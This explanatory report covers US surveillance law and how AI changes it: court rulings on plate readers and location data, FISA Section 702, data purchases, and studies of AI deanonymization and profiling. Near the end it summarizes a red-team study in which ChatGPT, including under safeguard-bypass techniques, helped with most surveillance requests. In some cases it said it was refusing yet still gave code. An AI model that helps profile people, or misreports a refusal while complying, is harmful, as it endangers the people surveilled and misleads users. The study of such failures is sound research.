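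In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a narrowly divided court held that looking through these images was a search. The majority considered what the police could deduce by combining the images with other information, so it mattered little that no single picture identified anyone. The dissenters objected that the planes couldn't photograph people at night or reliably follow a person from one day to the next. The majority answered that gaps in tracking don't protect people with predictable routines, since a dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably someone who lives there.

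### Number-plate readers

Number-plate readers are a difficult case. Like Location History, the source of the phone records in *Chatrie*, they record everyone and let the police look back in time, but they capture only cars on public roads, and only where there is a camera. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper was "rudimentary", which favors drivers, and partly because it tracked travel only on public roads, which favors the police.

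Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that challenges to plate readers have almost uniformly failed. According to DLG Learning Center's *Plate Readers and Plain View*, the Fifth Circuit ruled against a defendant named Porter, finding that plate data is less comprehensive than cell-site records. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr described *United States v. Riley*, the first ruling he knew of after *Chatrie*. California police investigating two kidnappings had obtained four photographs of a suspect's car from each of two cities' cameras. The judge found no search because so few images couldn't reveal the suspect's complete routes or private associations.

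Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma was an exception. In October 2026 she relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to rule in *United States v. Kyle* that a Tulsa County deputy had conducted an illegal search. The deputy had looked up a car in Flock's database because it had California plates. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had seen no violation. The database returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states.

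In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Hill had warned that networks like Flock's might grow into the equivalent of drones watching every vehicle in a city. Lewis wrote that a camera gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location", and that judges may not speculate about what Flock's network could become. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court said that its rules must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. That gives judges some authority to look ahead, but not to systems that nobody is building yet.

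Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, far below the 101 a day in *Carpenter*. If the frequency of sightings decides the question, Lewis has the better argument on present evidence. Hill's position is stronger if what matters is that an officer with no suspicion can retrieve any driver's past from a database. *Chatrie* partly supports her, since Kagan wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". On that reasoning, the judge in *Riley* should have considered what the network could have shown about the suspect, not just how many photographs it returned.

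*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) concludes that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the rulings described here favor the police. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* correctly notes that *Chatrie* never mentions plate readers, but Flock sells them and has an interest in a narrow reading of the decision.

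Two appeals could make the law clearer. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Lewis's court, heard arguments about plate readers in July 2026 and had not ruled by mid-September. The Fourth Circuit has *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, in which two Virginia drivers are challenging the city's whole camera network instead of a single search. Norfolk has nearly 200 cameras in 75 clusters, according to the Cato Institute's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. They recorded Lee Schmidt, one of the plaintiffs, 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. A trial judge ruled for the city in January 2026 because the cameras don't capture the whole of people's movements.

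The Fourth Circuit must now decide how far its Baltimore decision extends. The Baltimore planes followed people continuously during the day, while Norfolk's cameras leave gaps that an analyst has to fill by guessing. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* argues that the court should also consider the other surveillance systems the cameras connect to. EPIC (2026) similarly argues that the court should consider how plate records can be combined with other data to infer who people are.

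An experiment could settle much of the factual dispute. Volunteers would drive normally for a month with GPS loggers in their cars. Analysts would get only the plate records and try to reconstruct where each volunteer lived, worked, worshipped and saw a doctor, first by hand and then with AI. If they usually succeeded, it would be hard to describe the network as a set of isolated snapshots. If they found little beyond the volunteers' commutes, the Norfolk judge's distinction would look sound.

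### Whether analysis alone can be a search

All these cases are about the police getting information from somewhere, even if only from a shared database. An agency that runs software on its own records may not be getting anything new. Judges have traditionally treated the Fourth Amendment as a limit on how officials obtain information, not on how they analyze it. A detective who rereads old case files and notices a pattern hasn't searched anyone. One can argue the same about police who use a program to find such a pattern in a second among a million photographs of cars that they lawfully hold.

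Other precedents support the opposite view. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to search it. In 1989 it treated the chemical analysis of railway workers' urine as a further invasion of privacy, beyond collecting the sample. In 2001, in a case where police had used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house, it rejected the argument that this was not a search because they had only inferred what was happening inside.

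The closest case, *United States v. Hasbajrami*, concerns foreign-intelligence data. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that searching for a particular person in messages already collected under Section 702 could raise a Fourth Amendment question separate from their collection. In December 2024, a trial judge in Brooklyn ruled that the government should have had a warrant to run such searches on Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted of trying to support terrorists. She still allowed the evidence because the officials had acted in good faith.

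In most of these examples, the government had something but did not yet know what was in it, such as unread messages or untested urine. The same reasoning easily covers a language model that reads millions of stored emails, since the software is opening material that no analyst has seen. It is harder to apply to a model that infers someone's religion from license plate sightings, because anyone who opens the file can already see each sighting. Courts would need something like the mosaic theory to treat the inference itself as a search.

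Gorsuch's approach would divide the cases similarly. He defines searching as looking through something to find something, which fairly describes what the software does. But the Amendment protects a person's own papers and effects. Stored emails might qualify, while a photograph the police took of a passing car probably belongs to the police.

Any rule would also have to be one that can be applied before the software runs. Kagan repeated the old principle that a search is "good or bad when it starts", so whether using an AI counts as a search can't depend on what it happens to discover, however intimate. A court could instead look at what the officer asks for. Under that test, counting the cars on a road each hour would not be a search, but asking for one driver's habits and associates would be.

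A case that settles whether AI analysis of lawfully recorded video is a search would need unusually simple facts. Suppose a city records its streets for traffic planning, keeps the video for a year, and can show in court that the recording was lawful. The police then use AI to trace one woman through the archive without a warrant. The software infers which political meetings she attends, and prosecutors use this against her. She asks the judge to exclude only the AI's output. Because the police didn't compel, buy or borrow the video, the judge couldn't avoid the issue by finding a fault in how they got it. To settle the question, the judge would also have to decide whether a search took place before considering the officers' good faith, which appeals courts often use to leave a constitutional question unanswered.

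Such a case may take a long time to arrive. The woman would have to learn that the police had used the software, and prosecutors who wanted to protect the tool could drop the evidence before a judge ruled on it.

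## What statutes let agencies collect, buy and search

While the constitutional questions remain unresolved, agencies work mainly from statutes, a presidential order and their own manuals. Most of these rules depend on how an agency gets its information. An agency needs a judge's approval to wiretap an American for foreign intelligence, but it may not need that approval to buy the same person's location history.

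### Wiretaps that need a judge

Under the original part of FISA, the government needs a court order for almost every person it wiretaps inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven members are federal trial judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The application must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group, and that the target uses the phone line or account the government wants to wiretap. An American can qualify as an agent, but not solely because of speech the First Amendment protects.

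The court issues few of these individual orders. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 278 in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were U.S. persons. The judges sometimes refuse applications, as they did in January 2025 when the FBI hadn't shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place to be monitored.

The judge usually hears only the government's side, so the process depends heavily on the government's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Since 2024, officials have had to certify that each application is accurate and to include evidence that favors the target.

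### How Section 702 works

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 to allow surveillance of foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. Under Section 702, the FISA court approves a set of rules once a year, and the agencies pick the targets themselves.

1. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want. The court has approved four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking.
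2. The court reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what they keep and share about Americans, and for searching the results. It can approve them for up to a year or send them back. It refused the first drug-trafficking application because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter standard for information about U.S. persons.
3. An analyst at the NSA or FBI picks an email address or phone number and writes down the facts suggesting that its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. No judge sees this choice. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterward.
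4. The government orders a company to hand over the target's communications.
5. The agencies store the raw messages and search them. The FBI gets only the messages of targets relevant to its own full national-security investigations, about 3 percent of the total in 2025.

A 2024 law expanded the government's power to demand help with surveillance. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government can now demand help from a "dizzying range" of companies.

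ODNI estimates that the number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, an increase of 30 percent in two years. A target can be a group as well as a person, and the agencies count two addresses as two targets until they learn that one person uses both.

ODNI stresses that Section 702 doesn't permit bulk collection, because an analyst must justify every target. The agencies cannot legally target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. But when a legitimate target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, so the growth in targets has probably brought in more Americans' messages.

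### Searching for Americans

A U.S.-person query is a search of these stored messages for a particular American, for example by email address. The dispute over Section 702 is mostly about these searches. To run one, an FBI agent must have specific facts suggesting that it will find foreign intelligence, write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or FBI lawyer, but never needs a judge's permission. The Justice Department audits the searches within 180 days. Since 2024 the FBI may not search the messages solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet its duties in court cases.

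| Period | Terms for U.S. persons that the FBI searched |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 |

The last three figures match ODNI's current table, which doesn't go back to 2022. The earliest figure comes from FBI statistics, as the news site anoni.net reports in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

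These are counts of search terms, so one American with a phone and three email addresses could account for four. The FBI sometimes runs searches in batches, and if one of fifty terms belongs to an American, it counts all fifty. Both practices make the number of Americans searched for look larger than it is.

Uncounted searches are a more serious problem. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that an FBI "filtering" tool let agents search the messages without giving a reason, getting approval or having the search counted. The department said it had switched the tool off by early 2025. Unrecorded searches may therefore explain some of the steep fall to 5,518.

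On 17 March 2026 the court approved the program for another year in an opinion the government has kept secret. In Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), a person familiar with the ruling said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that agencies must "re-engineer" the tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans. The Brennan Center says the Justice Department apparently approved of the newer FBI tool. If so, the department and the court disagree about what counts as a search, a disagreement that would be harder to fix than careless record-keeping.

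Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses". The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review the court's significant opinions for release. That period ended in mid-September, but the opinion was still unpublished in early December.

### Why collection continues after the law lapsed

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, most recently 20 April 2026. That month the House voted 235–191 to renew it for three years, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but the Senate didn't agree. Short extensions kept the law in force until 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the authority lapsed for the first time since 2008. President Trump had made a deal harder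 by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to run ODNI temporarily. Democratic support for the law then collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because, under a transition clause, existing orders "shall continue in effect" until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), written ten days after the lapse. The court's March approval lasts a year, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey the government's orders. They remain protected from lawsuits when they comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. A company that argued its duty ended with the statute would probably lose, because the court rejected a similar argument in 2008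 after an earlier surveillance law expired.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after that date. A court that approved 606 individual targets last year probably couldn't handle 350,000. Many current targets wouldn't qualify anyway. A foreign engineer, for example, may have useful intelligence about a weapons program without being an agent of a foreign power. In June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to look for other ways to collect such intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

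The lapse also removed some protection for Americans abroad. Section 702 was in the same part of FISA as a rule requiring a court order to target a U.S. person abroad, and the whole part expired. Court orders already in force continue, but Americans abroad are now protected from new surveillance conducted overseas mainly by a presidential order that requires the attorney general to approve it.

### Renewal and the warrant dispute

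Officials say that losing Section 702 would be dangerous. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a good argument for keeping the program, but it doesn't show that agents need to search the data for Americans without a warrant. If those searches required a warrant, the NSA could still read a foreign target's mail.

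The stronger objection to requiring a warrant is that agencies may not have probable cause when they first search for an American. ODNI says these searches are often a first step in checking a possible threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). A search can also help the person, by revealing that foreign hackers have targeted them or by clearing someone who shares a suspect's name.

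Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the government shouldn't collect Americans' messages without probable cause and then search them without it too. They also point to past misuse. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI's figures give some idea of how a warrant rule would affect its searches. In 2025 about 3,900 of its search terms belonged to people it was already investigating, and it used about 800 mainly to protect the person concerned. Agents could probably get warrants for some of the people under investigation, and most bills allow exceptions for consent and emergencies. The rule would mainly hinder searches where the FBI had some reason to check a person but too little evidence to satisfy a judge. The FBI could help settle the matter by publishing how many of those searches revealed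 a threat it would otherwise have missed.

The Brooklyn judge in the Hasbajrami case held that these searches presumptively need a warrant, but the FISA court ruled in 2024 that they don't. In March 2026, Hasbajrami's case was before the federal appeals court in New York for the second time. The Research Service notes that even if he wins, the FISA court could keep approving warrantless searches. Federal trial judges in that circuit could then exclude the results as evidence, but that would matter only in prosecutions.

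In April, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, offered a compromise amendment that would let the FBI run a search but generally require a court order before agents could access the results, according to a statement from Himes's office (2026). That answers part of the timing objection, because a finding that someone has been writing to a terrorist would itself be evidence to show the judge.

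By autumn Himes wanted to renew the law before the Democratic majorities elected in November take over both chambers. He predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also favors acting before the new Congress, while Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms. A coalition of 27 groups has asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators hadn't settled the question by 18 November, and Congress hadn't renewed the law when December began.

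### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

FISA mostly covers surveillance inside the United States or aimed at Americans. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, instead governs much of what the NSA collects abroad. No court approves this collection, and a president can rewrite the order without Congress.

Americans' messages can end up in collection under the order because an email between two people in Chicago may pass through a cable or data center overseas. In 2013 the Washington Post, using Edward Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's foreign data centers. The NSA can't use the order to target someone in Chicago, but it can pick up that person's messages while collecting other traffic.

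Searches of this material can have weaker safeguards than Section 702 searches. In February 2022, Wyden and another senator disclosed that the CIA had been collecting data in bulk under the order, including some about Americans. According to recommendations by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an analyst searching for an American saw an on-screen reminder that the search needed a foreign-intelligence purpose but didn't have to record that purpose. President Biden later issued another executive order restricting bulk interception to listed purposes, such as countering terrorism and cyberattacks.

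The Pentagon's intelligence agencies apply Executive Order 12333 through a 2016 manual, which counts information as "collected" when an agency receives it. The manual makes exceptions for information that staff only view online, without copying, saving or using it, and for information that another intelligence agency passes along. An AI system that reads a web page and writes a summary has used the page, so the agency should count it as collected. An office that receives another intelligence agency's report based on purchased phone data can say that it did not collect the data.

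Under the manual, analysts should tailor searches to return as little irrelevant information about Americans as practicable, and agencies need procedures for recording why someone searched unreviewed material for a U.S. person. These rules apply whether or not the analyst uses AI. But they bind only the Pentagon's intelligence staff, and normally only the Pentagon and its overseers learn of violations.

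### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with the files they keep on people. An agency may not disclose a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it covers only records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier.

The Privacy Act also has about a dozen exceptions. Employees of the same agency may share a record if they need it for their work, and the Department of Homeland Security treats itself as one agency, so ICE can use files that border officers compiled. An agency can also share records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with its original reason for collecting them. The agency must announce each routine use publicly in advance, but it writes the description itself and can make it broad. A third exception lets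 an agency share particular records when the head of a law-enforcement agency requests them in writing.

People who win a Privacy Act case may still get no money. The Social Security Administration gave the Transportation Department a pilot's medical records, which revealed that he had HIV. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that even if the agencies had willfully broken the Act, he could recover damages only for financial losses, not for distress. Someone whose benefit file helps ICE find a relative will rarely be able to prove a financial loss.

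Laws written for one kind of record often restrict agencies more than general privacy laws do. Tax law sets exact conditions for releasing an address, so a judge could count how many times the IRS violated them when it shared addresses with ICE. A standard as loose as "compatible" would not allow such a count.

The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as which protests they attend, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is relevant to authorized law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is broad, but a protester can still argue in court that a record falls outside it. The same rule applies to a file that an AI system compiles on someone's political views if the agency keeps the file and looks it up by name.

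### Buying what a judge might refuse

Agencies that buy personal data argue that the Fourth Amendment limits what the government takes and doesn't apply to purchases from a willing seller. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision on cellphone location records, as applying to purchases. In December 2023 Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, told Senator Ron Wyden that he knew of no law or ruling that required a court order to buy data also available to foreign governments and private companies.

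A gap in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 helps agencies buy data. The Act forbids phone and email companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't stop them from giving many of those records to other businesses, or stop those businesses from selling them to the government. The Act doesn't cover most phone apps that collect location data. FISA's definition of surveillance doesn't include purchases either.

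The known buyers include spy agencies and local police. In a letter from the same month as Moultrie's, the NSA's director said the agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States, but not location data from phones it knew were being used there. In April 2026 the research group Citizen Lab identified customers of Webloc, the phone-location product that ICE uses. Demand Progress' *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026) lists the US military, the Texas Department of Public Safety, New York City prosecutors and police in Los Angeles, Dallas and Baltimore among those customers. A customer list does not show how often buyers search the data or whom they search for.

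In a 2022 report, the intelligence agencies' outside advisers found that existing rules encouraged the agencies to buy data. The advisers recommended that the agencies find out what they were buying, write common standards for it, and adopt stricter rules for the most sensitive data. The first recommendation implied that nobody in charge had a full list of what the agencies bought.

ODNI's 2024 policy follows much of this advice. Agencies must document what sensitive data they buy and why, and add safeguards such as limits on who can search it. The policy doesn't require a judge's approval or ban buying any kind of data. It also covers only the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't bind ICE or the police.

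Regulators have put some limits on data sellers but have tended not to restrict government buyers. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the location broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of unlawfully selling sensitive location data. Venntel had sold data to ICE and border officers. The settlement barred both companies from selling sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

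The Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision weakens but doesn't defeat the case for buying location data without a warrant. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to Google's location records, and its reasoning seems to cover apps' records equally well. Agencies can still argue that they didn't compel anyone to hand over the data. But the Court has long held that a hotel clerk can't consent to a police search of a guest's room, because the privacy right is the guest's. If location history belongs to the user in the same way, the broker's willingness to sell it shouldn't matter.

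The government's best defense of its purchases is that brokers sell location data to advertisers, hedge funds and anyone else who pays, and it is difficult to call something private when thousands of strangers can buy it. But most people don't know about these sales, and a court that doubted whether Google's users really chose to share their movements may doubt it even more about the users of a weather app. On balance, *Chatrie* makes a successful challenge more likely, but agencies will keep treating the purchases as lawful until a court rules.

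That ruling may take years, because a defendant would first have to learn that the case against them began with purchased data, which prosecutors might not reveal. People facing deportation have even less chance to raise the issue, because the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that immigration courts can generally use evidence from an illegal search.

### One week of movements, four ways

Suppose a federal agent wants to know where a nurse in Ohio, a US citizen, went last week. The agent has a hunch about her but not probable cause.

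| Route | What the agent could get | The rule | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant to her phone company | About 700 locations, at the rate in *Carpenter* | The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause | A judge |
| Purchase from a broker | A location whenever certain apps report one | Agencies say no warrant is needed, and no higher court has decided | Officials, under agency policy |
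| Number-plate reader | About 28 sightings of her car, at the rate in the Norfolk case | Most courts find no search, but state law may limit access | Usually nobody outside the police |
| Public posts | Places she mentions or photographs | No warrant for what anyone can see, though the Privacy Act limits files on protected speech | Usually nobody outside the agency |

A judge should refuse a warrant based only on a hunch. None of the other routes clearly requires more than that, although an agency's own policy might.

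Each source gives an incomplete picture. The purchased data may identify a phone only by a device number, so the agent has to look for the phone that is at her address overnight, and could pick her roommate's by mistake. The plate reader records her car even when her brother is driving it. Her posts show only the places she wants people to see. But if a phone and a car reach the same clinic within minutes of each other, on a day when she posts about a new job, both are probably hers. Software that compares the three sources could correct many of their errors and reconstruct much of the week of movements that the judge had refused to let the agent see.

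No federal statute clearly forbids the agent from combining the three. If the agency keeps the result under the nurse's name, the Privacy Act limits whom it may share the file with and what the file may say about her politics. The Act doesn't require the agent to have had a good reason for suspecting her.

### How far "lawful" restrains the analysis

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes limits how an agency can intercept and search messages. The agency may not use a model to wiretap an American without an order, or to search Section 702 messages only for evidence of tax fraud, and breaking some of these rules is a crime. For purchased and public data, the promise requires little more than following the agency's current policy, which officials can change.

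The stricter rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans apply when someone uses a term that identifies a U.S. person, such as a name. An analyst might instead ask a language model to read a month of raw Section 702 messages and list everyone who seems to be helping a foreign government. That request contains no such term, and because it seeks foreign intelligence, it may satisfy the general rule for searches. If the model's list includes a professor in Ohio, it is unclear whether the request counts as a U.S.-person query.

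The dispute over the filtering tools suggests that agencies may read the rule narrowly when new software allows it. Congress could close this gap in any renewal by basing the safeguards on what a search returns. Analysts who received an American's messages, or a description of them, would then need the same justification and approval as if they had searched for that person by name. Until Congress or the FISA court says so publicly, a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" can't know whether its model may do this kind of search without those steps.

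## Does AI change what surveillance can do?

Congress wrote most surveillance law when agencies needed people to read whatever they collected. Agencies never had enough readers, which protected many people whom the law did not. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, says profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical" but is now trivial. Ball goes further, arguing that whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone".

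The opposing view is that AI only speeds up familiar work, since detectives have always pieced together scattered facts. Some of the best support for this view comes from Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), who built a system for unmasking anonymous accounts. They write in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that their software relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. In their view, AI mainly makes the work cheaper.

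Both views can be right, because when searches become cheap enough, agencies run ones they would never have assigned staff to do. How much AI changes surveillance therefore depends on how far it has cut the cost and how well it does the work.

### What reading costs

Suppose an agency has a billion social media posts and wants to find those that discuss plans for a protest. At ten seconds a post, reading them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 1,400 people. At $30 an hour, their wages would come to about $83 million.

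AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. A billion posts of 100 tokens each make 100 billion tokens. Prices differ widely between models, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, a model could read all the posts for $100,000. At ten cents per million the cost would be $10,000, and at $10 it would be $1 million, still about one-eightieth of the wages. The agency would also have to pay for the posts, storage and someone to check the results.

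Comparing the model with human readers exaggerates the change somewhat, because no agency would have hired 1,400 people for this. Agencies would have used keyword searches, which computers have done cheaply for decades. But a keyword search for "protest" misses a post that says "see everyone at the courthouse at noon, bring water", and returns thousands of posts about protests in other countries. A language model can usually find the first kind of post and leave out the second.

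Investigating a person costs more than reading a post. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each account they tried to identify. At that rate, a police department could investigate 1,000 accounts that had posted about a demonstration for at most $4,000. Investigating 330 million people would cost between $330 million and $1.3 billion, which a national government could afford but would have to budget for.

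Some of the old limits remain. Officers still have to knock on doors, and an agency can't analyze records it doesn't have. But AI might also make it easier to collect information. Ball gives a hypothetical in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-powered fake accounts that spend months earning the trust of protest organizers and then report on their private chats. Undercover work has always taken a lot of agents' time, so this would be a bigger change than reading records faster.

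A government that can use AI for mass surveillance may not want to. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nazzaro that it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's software for this purpose, given the legal restrictions. But Daniels thought the dispute reflected a wider concern about AI's ability to combine data.

### Identifying anonymous accounts

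Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They first used a language model to summarize each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 226 users correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. The researchers estimate that it did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

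These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that on harder cases a cautious system should return no match more often, without naming the wrong person more often.

A second test tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the researchers set the system so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45 percent of the owners. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. AI's main advantage over a detective, then, is its lower cost, while its advantage over earlier software is a new ability to match people using ordinary writing.

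AI's advantage is smaller when the data is already in tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix ratings. With the least information, the agents identified 79 percent of people and a classical matching method identified 56 percent. An agency with a table of purchased phone locations may therefore gain less from a language model than one with a large collection of posts.

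Posts by the same person are much easier to link when people write more. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tested whether their system could match them. When the system was set so that 90 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 3 percent of users whose two sets shared one film and 48 percent of those whose sets shared ten or more.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) tested how well newer models could identify people from interviews. The researchers had a language model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, then removed the obvious identifiers. The best five of 15 model configurations each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so an agency could run them on its own computers without a supplier's permission.

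Standard privacy measures helped only partly. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and places in 143 of the interviews that at least one model had already identified. At least one model could still identify 85 percent of them. Instructing the models not to identify anyone worked better, cutting their average success rate from 75 to 22 percent, but an agency that wanted names would leave that instruction out.

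Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population, because everyone in the test had a public profile. They also examined 1,250 real interviews with professionals, which Anthropic had published without names, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The true figure could be higher, because they used a smaller model for at least part of that work and had no list of the interviewees' names to check against. Still, 3.4 percent is probably a better guide than 48 percent to how often an agency could identify a random person from their writing.

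### Inferring what people haven't said

An agency may care less about someone's name than about their politics, religion or health. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to identify people as Republicans or Democrats from their posts on subjects other than politics. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1, the model scored 0.80 on Reddit users and 0.69 on members of a debating site. Posts about religion or economics revealed more about a writer's party than posts about sports or music.

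The Reddit users were committed partisans who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, so the model would probably do worse on people with weaker views. Newer models might do better. GPT-4o was only slightly better at judging a single text than older software trained specifically for this task, but it needed only an instruction, while the older software needed someone to collect thousands of labeled examples to train it.

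A score of 0.80 means roughly one guess in five was wrong. Guesses with that error rate are a poor basis for an entry in a named person's government file, though they may be good enough for a campaign choosing whom to send advertisements.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human experts at profiling people. Thirty computer scientists agreed to be profiled, and both the agents and the experts started with only a name and an employer. The experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. An agent based on GPT-4o took about five minutes and found 70 facts, 92 percent of them correct. It declined to profile 30 percent of the people, while a version based on a Google model declined 3 percent.

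At 92 percent accuracy, each profile of 70 statements contains about five false ones. Another version of the agent produced about 100 statements per person, of which about 21 were false. An officer could not easily tell which statements were false, and checking them all would use up much of the time the software had saved. Computer scientists leave an unusually full public record, so an agent would probably find less about most people.

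Better evidence is hard to get. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the profiling abilities of language models as an open question, because a good test would need a large set of real people's activities labeled with their true sensitive traits, and collecting that data would invade their privacy. Agencies that hold tax, benefit and immigration files could run such a test more easily than university researchers, but the same objection would apply.

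### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

AI can also help people design surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes a case study in which researchers sent 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, profiling individuals and inferring private traits. Half were plain requests, and the rest used known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

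ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 73 of the 110 overall. It helped most readily with requests that combined several areas, such as designing a social credit system, and with physical infrastructure such as cameras. It helped less readily with disinformation or automated systems that act with little human review. In a few cases it said it was refusing but still provided code for a narrower version of the task.

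The researchers chose the requests to cover a range of topics, not to match what people typically ask, so these numbers don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They tried each request in a single fresh session, apart from some retries, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model answered. They judged the answers by reading them, so they couldn't tell whether all the advice would work in practice. Some of it, such as how far apart to place cameras, is ordinary engineering knowledge that a security contractor would have.

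This kind of help adds little for ICE, which already pays Palantir. It could matter more to a small police department with no programmers, or to a private stalker. The results also give reason to doubt that training a model to refuse will by itself stop surveillance work, particularly when a request looks like a routine technical task.

### Why searching everyone produces false alarms

By lowering the cost of analysis, AI makes it tempting to search the whole population for a few dangerous people. Suppose there are 3,000 targets among 330 million people, and a program catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 2,970 people and wrongly flag about 330,000. Fewer than 1 percent of the people flagged would be targets.

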